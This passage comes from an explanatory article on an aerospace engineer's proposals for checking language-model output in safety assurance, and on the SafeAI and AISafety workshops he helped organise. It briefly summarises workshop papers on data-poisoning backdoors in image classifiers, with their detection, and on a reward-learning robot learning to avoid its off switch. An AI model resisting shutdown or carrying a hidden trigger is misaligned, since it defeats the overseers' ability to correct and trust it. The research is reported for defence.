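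He also mentions a variant in which the model produces "good guesses" and a separate program checks them. This suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Planning a drone's route around a dozen no-fly zones is difficult, but checking that a finished route avoids them takes a few lines of code. With a solver, the risk is that the model sets up the wrong problem, for example by subtracting, whereas a checker may fail to test for something that matters, such as whether the route is too long for the battery.

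Four months later, in *Rapid Intelligent Systems Engineering*, Lee and Castillo-Effen (2024) extended the idea to a group of AI agents for concept, development and testing work. (This is Thomas Lee, who is not connected to the CSIRO work.) The agents would work through a problem in several rounds, using simulators, planners and solvers. Lee and Castillo-Effen listed "lack of reasoning capabilities" among the weaknesses of generative AI.

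That item is out of date, because leading models now reason through research-level mathematics and are unlikely to get this sum wrong. The agents, however, have proved promising. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues at Collins Aerospace report progress in connecting OpenAI's Codex coding agents to a set of formal-proof tools for critical software.

The rule applies even if models are good at arithmetic, because engineers can verify an adder once and then know why its answers are right. A language model's track record is weaker evidence, particularly if the supplier replaces the model next month. Better models also make the remaining errors harder to spot by eye, so the case for using a separate checker on the most important outputs is probably stronger than it was in 2024.

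### From sentences to temporal logic

The most promising use of the rule in his slides is translating written requirements into temporal logic. Few engineers write temporal logic comfortably, and tools such as the geofence search can't run without it. Castillo-Effen wants a language model to turn English into an intermediate form that tools can use to find violations and monitor a system as it runs. *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), which he cites as close to his own work, uses language models at several stages of such a translation. One of his additions is an executable intermediate form, which would let software detect and correct some of the errors.

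It would not detect all of them. Take the requirement that whenever a drone releases its payload, it later returns to base. Let $r$ mean that the drone is releasing the payload and $b$ that it is at base. The box means "always", as before, and the diamond means "now or at some later time". The correct translation is

$$\square\,(r \rightarrow \Diamond\, b)$$

Now suppose the model puts the brackets in the wrong place:

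$$(\square\, r) \rightarrow \Diamond\, b$$

This formula means that if the drone releases its payload at every moment of the flight, it will be at base at some point. No drone releases its payload at every moment, so every flight satisfies the formula, including one in which the drone drops the package and flies out to sea. The formula is still grammatical, so a search could check 500 simulated flights against it and find no violation, and the result could be submitted to CertGATE as evidence.

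So the checker can establish that the system meets the formula, but it can't detect when the formula differs from what the customer meant. This is again the gap between verification and validation, and a language model can widen it by making it easy to produce formulas that are tedious to read.

Engineers can use software to test whether the "if" part of a formula ever comes true, which would expose the misplaced brackets. They can also have two models translate the same sentence separately and use a solver to compare the results, although both models may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. The best check is probably to show an engineer example flights that the formula accepts, because even someone who can't read temporal logic will object to the flight out to sea.

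Recent work is moving toward this kind of help. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues (2026) connected a language-model agent to a model checker, a program that tests a formula against every behavior of a system model. The agent helps users write temporal properties and uses the checker's feedback to help explain and validate them. They present it as a proof of concept, with examples to show feasibility, so it gives little evidence of how often the translations are correct. Several of Castillo-Effen's former co-authors have also studied translation at GE Aerospace. *Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs*, by Meng, Lorch and colleagues, covers both temporal logic and first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists".

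A certifier would need to interpret the error rate from any such study carefully before relying on it. If a model translates 97% of requirements correctly, a project with 300 requirements would end up with about nine wrong formulas, and the certifier couldn't tell from the percentage which ones were wrong.

### Questioning an assurance case

Another use is to let people question a digital assurance case in ordinary language, as in the turbulence question. Castillo-Effen also imagines someone asking where the most pressing assurance deficiencies are for a firefighting mission, given the current weather. He depicts the language model sending queries to the case, so the calculator rule can apply here too, with the model translating the question and the database retrieving the answer.

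Questions that the assurance case can't answer are difficult to handle. If it contains no evidence about turbulence, the right reply is that there is none, which is an important finding. But a language model's training lets it easily produce three sensible paragraphs on gust loads, which a mission commander might well mistake for the results of an assessment. A sound interface would link each statement in an answer to a particular claim or piece of evidence in the assurance case, and omit any statement it couldn't link.

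Language models may be safer as critics of safety arguments than as writers of them, because a bad objection wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a bad argument can be accepted. Castillo-Effen lists "devil's advocate/contrarian" among the roles that generative AI could play, along with facilitator and cheap but unreliable expert. He doesn't connect this role to assurance cases, but a model could search for defeaters, which CertGATE doesn't do. Khakzad and colleagues had already evaluated GPT-4 Turbo at producing defeaters in 2024. The main risk would be assuming that an argument is sound because the model raised no objections.

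### The drone-delivery experiments

In the May 2024 slides, Castillo-Effen describes two experiments as ongoing. Both start from a short description of a mission in which a small drone carries a payload over enemy territory while avoiding no-fly zones. The drone hovers about two feet above the ground for two seconds, drops the payload within five meters of the target and returns to base. The payload weighs up to 35 pounds, and the trip may be 13 miles each way.

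In the first experiment, a language model derives high-level requirements and a basic breakdown of the drone's functions. Following the calculator rule, an aircraft performance simulator then validates the model's output. If the model proposes an airframe that can't lift 35 pounds and fly 26 miles in total, the simulator will show it. But it can't detect a missing requirement, such as what the drone should do if a person is standing at the delivery point.

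In the second, the model looks for hazards by following Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases. An analyst goes through the system's control actions and asks how each could be unsafe. For "release the payload", the drone might release it too high, or fail to release it and run out of battery flying back with the 35-pound load. The method gives the model a structure, but no solver can check for hazards nobody thought of. A human analyst would have to judge the list, ideally by comparing it with one that experienced people had made without the model.

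Neither these slides nor the September ones include results from either experiment. Both decks do include a sensible plan for measuring improvement, which is to do the same task with and without AI and judge the outputs against criteria set in advance. According to both decks, this first requires a way to gauge how big or hard a task is.

He expects AI to help most in these early stages of a project. They matter because defects become more expensive to remove as development goes on. A chart in the May slides shows the cost rising by 3 to 6 times and then by 20 to 100 times. This is also a reason for caution, because early work has the fewest tools for catching a model's mistakes, and a bad requirement missed then is expensive to fix later.

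### When would he trust it with something critical?

Castillo-Effen says that generative AI could serve as a translator in high-criticality situations if its accuracy "can be guaranteed" or if engineers add ways of corroborating its output. It is hard to see how anyone could guarantee the accuracy of a general-purpose language model, especially one that its supplier keeps changing, so in practice engineers have to corroborate the output. A check is useful only to the extent that it is independent. For requirements, that means a person, or a test that a person designed, must compare the formula with what the customer wants.

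He also calls the chat interface "broken" because it doesn't adjust how assertive it sounds to how valid its answer is, "like humans do". In September he and Lee added "deceptive". Humans don't always make that adjustment well, but the problem matters in practice for the project with 300 translated requirements. If the model could reliably mark 40 of them as doubtful, and the nine bad ones were among the 40, a reviewer could focus on those. If it presents all 300 with equal confidence, the reviewer has to read every one closely.

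Much of this complaint still applies. Tahat and colleagues use far more capable models than he had in 2024, but they still list hallucinations (confident fabrications) first among the obstacles to using language models in safety-critical work.

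## What did the SafeAI and AISafety workshops do, and what was his part?

SafeAI and AISafety were workshops where safety engineers met machine-learning researchers and people who study whether AI could wipe out humanity. Castillo-Effen's slides are mostly about aircraft, drones and certification, while several of his fellow organizers worked on much longer-term risks.

Workshops like these last a day or two and have their own reviewers and calls for papers. SafeAI ran alongside the winter conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and AISafety alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), usually in summer.

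### The organizers

SafeAI came first, in Honolulu on January 27, 2019. Castillo-Effen was one of five editors of its papers, published as *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, and the only one who worked for a company. The others were Huáscar Espinoza of CEA, a French public research organization, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool and José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València.

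He does not appear to have helped start AISafety, which began in Macao in August 2019. He isn't among the eight editors of Espinoza, Yu and colleagues' *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* or on the organizing committee listed in the call for papers. He joined for the next edition, as an editor of Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues' *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020*, and remained an organizer through 2024.

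Organizations concerned with existential risk were involved from the start. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) co-organized the first SafeAI, and its post *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) gives the aim as embedding safety in the wider field of AI. CSER also sponsored the first AISafety, according to its page on that workshop. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and Xin Cynthia Chen, then at the University of Hong Kong, were organizers of AISafety from 2019 and of SafeAI from 2020. John McDermid, who joined both teams in 2020, had a background in assurance instead. He directed a program on assuring autonomous systems at the University of York, where the AMLAS guidance on safety cases for machine learning was developed.

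The reviewers were just as mixed. The SafeAI 2021 reviewers included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, both known for work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Others were engineers from Renault, NVIDIA, Intel and the car-parts maker DENSO. Castillo-Effen was also a reviewer.

It is hard to tell how much of the work he did personally. He isn't an author of any paper in the programs of SafeAI 2019, 2021 and 2023 or AISafety 2024, so in those years his part was to help select and present other people's research. The organizers' introductions don't show his own views either, because they are collective texts. From 2021 to 2024 the organizers reused whole paragraphs almost word for word, including a call to "bridge the short-term with the long-term perspectives", which he signed three times, each time with at least seven other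 people.

### Eleven editions

Castillo-Effen was an organizer or editor of every workshop in this table except AISafety 2019.

| Workshop | Date | Place | Submissions | Full papers accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2019 | January 27, 2019 | Honolulu | 33 | 12 | 36% |
| AISafety 2019 | August 11–12, 2019 | Macao | — | — | — |
| SafeAI 2020 | February 7, 2020 | New York | 45 | 13 | 29% |
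| AISafety 2020 | January 2021 | Online / Yokohama | — | — | — |
| SafeAI 2021 | February 8, 2021 | Online | 44 | 13 | 30% |
| AISafety 2021 | August 2021 | Online | — | — | — |
| SafeAI 2022 | February 2022 | Online | — | — | — |
| AISafety 2022 | July 24–25, 2022 | Vienna | — | — | — |
| SafeAI 2023 | February 13–14, 2023 | Washington, DC | 48 | 17 | 35% |
| AISafety 2023 | August 21–22, 2023 | Macao | — | — | — |
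| AISafety 2024 | August 4, 2024 | Jeju, South Korea | 11 | 8 | 73% |

Only the first of these rates differs from the published one by more than rounding. Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues (2019), in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference*, give SafeAI's first acceptance rate as 39%, but 12 papers out of 33 is 36%. (Thirteen papers would make 39%, and the proceedings do contain a thirteenth item besides the posters, which goes with an invited talk.)

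SafeAI was somewhat selective, accepting about one in three submissions as full papers across the four editions for which figures are available. Posters were easier to get accepted. In 2020 the organizers took 15 posters and two talks as well as the 13 papers, for an overall acceptance rate of 67%, according to Bang, Barash and colleagues (2020), in *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program*. At least two people reviewed each submission to the 2021, 2023 and 2024 workshops, and they could see who had written it.

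Because of the pandemic, the conference hosting AISafety 2020 moved to January 2021. The editors still put the workshop's papers online in July 2020, so the authors waited six months to discuss them. SafeAI 2022 was held online, and Castillo-Effen was still one of the nine editors of *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022). AISafety met in person again that summer, according to *The IJCAI-ECAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022). A year later it merged with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward and penalty, to form *The IJCAI-23 Joint Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

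### Ten minutes and a critic

*The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) describes how the sessions ran. A session chair introduced the speakers, who each had ten minutes, and kept time. After the talks, a "discussant" critically reviewed all the papers in the session, and then the speakers, the discussant and the audience debated them.

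The talks were short because longer and more detailed ones "may alienate some of the attendees" at an interdisciplinary meeting, according to the call for papers in CPS-VO's *SafeAI 2021*. The call also says that discussants would typically be reviewers or speakers from other sessions. This arrangement is clever because it gives someone who works on adversarial attacks, for example, a reason to read three papers about driving closely enough to criticize them in public.

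In the 2021 session on assuring AI-based systems, for example, Rob Ashmore and Alec Banks discussed whether test coverage measures are useful for neural networks, which matters to anyone trying to certify one. Gavin Leech, Nandi Schoots and Joar Skalse considered the safety of inductive logic programming, a technique that learns explicit rules from examples. A third team presented a way to assess how competent an automated driving function is. A discussant then had to comment on all three talks, and the obvious question is whether explicit rules would be easier to certify than a network whose coverage figures mean little.

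The organizers seem to have worried that people from different fields would attack one another. In their opening slides for 2020, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that one could probably "harshly criticise any paper here today", since each had likely missed some important issue. They asked for constructive criticism and said the AI safety community must be "voraciously interdisciplinary" to be useful.

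Bloomfield and Rushby want a separate team to argue against an assurance case, and the discussant plays a similar role. But ten minutes is not long to challenge a safety argument with forty claims. The proceedings contain papers but no transcripts, so someone reading a 2021 paper today can't tell whether the discussant found serious flaws in it.

### What people presented

The first best-paper award went to a paper on hidden backdoors in neural networks by Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM Research. An attacker could add photos of stop signs with a yellow sticker to the training data and label them as speed-limit signs. The trained network would pass ordinary tests because it reads normal signs correctly, but it would misread any stop sign with that sticker. Chen's team examined the activity inside the network for all the training images with the same label. The network uses different features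 to classify real speed-limit signs and doctored stop signs, so their activity tends to form two separate clusters, and an engineer can inspect the suspicious one.

This is useful evidence for an assurance case, and no amount of normal testing could provide it. But getting it requires access to the training data, which a company that buys a finished model may not have.

Other papers in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* listing were on very different subjects from this one. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison wrote about the "big red button" problem, in which a robot that learns from rewards may learn to avoid being switched off because it gets no rewards while it is off. They proposed that pressing the button should move the robot into a simulated world, where it keeps collecting rewards and so never learns that the button could stop them. Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik asked how many driving conditions,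 objects and events a self-driving car has to handle. Banks and Ashmore wrote about assuring the requirements for machine learning, which was probably the paper closest to Castillo-Effen's own interests. Peter Eckersley, of the Partnership on AI, gave an invited talk subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function". AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

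Assurance cases had their own session in 2020. One paper proposed ways to classify how a machine-learning component can contribute to a hazard. Another presented argument patterns for machine learning in safety-related systems, the same kind of template that AMLAS would use a year later. In 2023, Chiara Picardi and York colleagues presented a paper on "transfer assurance" for machine learning in autonomous systems, and another team discussed assurance cases for medical devices that learn.

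SafeAI 2023 was the largest edition for which figures are known, and it had the most prominent discussion of long-term risk. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists a panel on AGI and alignment with Russell, his Berkeley colleague Mark Nitzberg, and Song-Chun Zhu, who leads an institute for general AI in Beijing. A second panel, with speakers from Thales, Valeo and CEA, covered Confiance.ai, a French program on trustworthy AI for industry.

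The papers tended toward the second panel's topics. Three of the nine sessions that year had "robustness" in their titles, and none had "AGI". Exceptions included a paper from Stuart Russell's group on learning what people want from several teachers at once. Overall, long-term risk was better represented among the organizers and invited speakers than among the people who submitted papers. The organizers could invite Russell, but they couldn't control whether alignment researchers submitted their best work to a workshop attended largely by car engineers.

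### A map of AI safety

The organizers' most ambitious project was the AI Safety Landscape, an attempt to get all these people to agree on what the field contains. It began at the first AISafety workshop. The organizers reserved the whole second day for it, according to the call for papers on EasyChair's *AISafety 2019* page, with invited talks on each "dimension" of the landscape, structured panel discussions and a separate category of short position papers. McDermid spoke that day, according to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019* page.

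*AI Safety Landscape* (2020), a set of slides by Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, describes a second meeting, held at Bloomberg's offices on February 6, 2020, the day before SafeAI opened in New York. Castillo-Effen's name is on the cover, though he was not yet an AISafety organizer.

The organizers wanted more agreement on terms. In Castillo-Effen's geofence example, robustness is a drone's margin from breaking a requirement, while in many of the workshop papers it means a network's resistance to inputs that somebody has tampered with. The meanings of "assurance" differ even more. Castillo-Effen uses it for building justified confidence in a system, while DeepMind uses it for monitoring and controlling a system while it runs, in a three-part scheme that the slides name as a related initiative. Two people who agree that a drone needs more assurance could therefore do completely different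 work.

By the end of the meeting, participants had in mind an online, interactive knowledge base with different entry points for researchers, engineers, regulators and the public. It would map one community's terms onto another's and might later lead to standards. They had not decided whether it should be a wiki.

This is rather like the digital assurance case that Castillo-Effen proposed in 2024, which also has defined terms and a different view for each kind of reader. The slides also include the question of how to approve systems with many "unknown unknowns", a category he used in his own 2022 talk. He may have contributed these ideas, but he may equally have picked them up there, or everyone in the room may already have shared them.

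### Should the map include AGI?

The slides give arguments for and against including AGI in the map. Some problems of AGI, including value alignment and explainability, have counterparts in present-day systems, so leaving AGI out would divide a single subject. However, AGI was still hypothetical, and some of its problems would have no practical effect until much more powerful systems existed. Engineers and regulators might therefore find that part of the map less relevant in the near term.

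The case for including AGI in the map was stronger. An engineer who doesn't need that part can ignore it, especially if the map is interactive and shows each user a different view. Adding it later is harder if the categories were designed without it. The objection was also about timing, and objections of that kind weaken as the technology advances. In 2024 the AISafety organizers added a question about how to safeguard generative AI and large language models, which are not necessarily AGI but are much more general than a pedestrian detector.

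The subtitle of Hernández-Orallo's *AI Safety Landscape* (2020), a two-page paper for a conference on dependable computing, gives its scope as "short-term specific system engineering" to long-term AGI.

Participants also found many problems with the draft categories. Policy and governance were missing, and ethics might need its own category. Some wondered where to put interactions between machines, and whether monitoring a running system belonged under architecture. They also thought that "foundations" might have to be split in two, with theory in one part and context and risk assessment in the other. Such problems are normal in a first draft, but they were redesigning the top level of the map six months after starting, and the slides still list whether to build on existing taxonomies or start from scratch as an open question.

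### From landscape to consortium

By the end of the February 2020 meeting, individuals from more than a dozen organizations had promised to contribute effort. The organizers expected major contributions from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, McDermid's program at York, and DEEL, a research project on dependable machine learning. They planned to release a specification within a couple of months, covering governance, funding, the form of the landscape and a revised set of categories, and to hold the next meeting in Japan that summer.

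The pandemic put an end to the summer meeting, and the specification doesn't seem to have come out as planned, though some related work did. SafeAI 2020 had a session on the landscape, where one paper proposed a field of "AI forensics" and another described safety in terms of degrees of generality, capability and control. AISafety 2020 had a landscape session too. The landscape doesn't appear in the session titles of either 2021 workshop, SafeAI 2023 or AISafety 2024.

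A new body, the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety, then took up the idea. Its entry in a directory of standards organizations, *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), describes the aim as an interactive, consensus-based online knowledge base covering terminology, technologies, research gaps and the people working on each area. This is nearly the same as the product outlined at the February meeting. Mallah was the consortium's executive director in 2021, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Richard Mallah* page, which describes the job in the past tense.

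The directory lists the consortium as active, but nobody has updated the entry since October 2021. It is unclear how much of the knowledge base the consortium built, or whether it still exists. There is no public sign that Castillo-Effen took part. His documented connection with the landscape is that he is one of eight people named on the 2020 slides and was an organizer of the workshops that hosted it.

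A shared vocabulary would have been useful to Castillo-Effen, because an assurance case for a learned component has to use terms that a machine-learning team and a certifier understand in the same way. Without one, each project has to define its own terms.

### Did the workshops continue?

IJCAI's list of workshops for 2025 doesn't include AISafety, which appears to have stopped after 2024. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* that they accepted eight of the 11 submissions to the 2024 workshop. Eleven is very few for a team of ten organizers, and SafeAI had received more than four times as many the year before. The program still suited Castillo-Effen, with a keynote by Konstantin Dmitriev that covered aviation rules for machine learning and worked through a certification case from end to end.

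IJCAI hosted the first edition of a workshop on Safe Physical AI in 2026. Its subject is close to Castillo-Effen's, since physical AI means robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the world, but the workshop was not a continuation of AISafety.

SafeAI's last known edition was in Washington in February 2023, and it is uncertain whether AAAI has hosted another since. The "Safe AI" workshops at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025 and 2026 belong to a different series.
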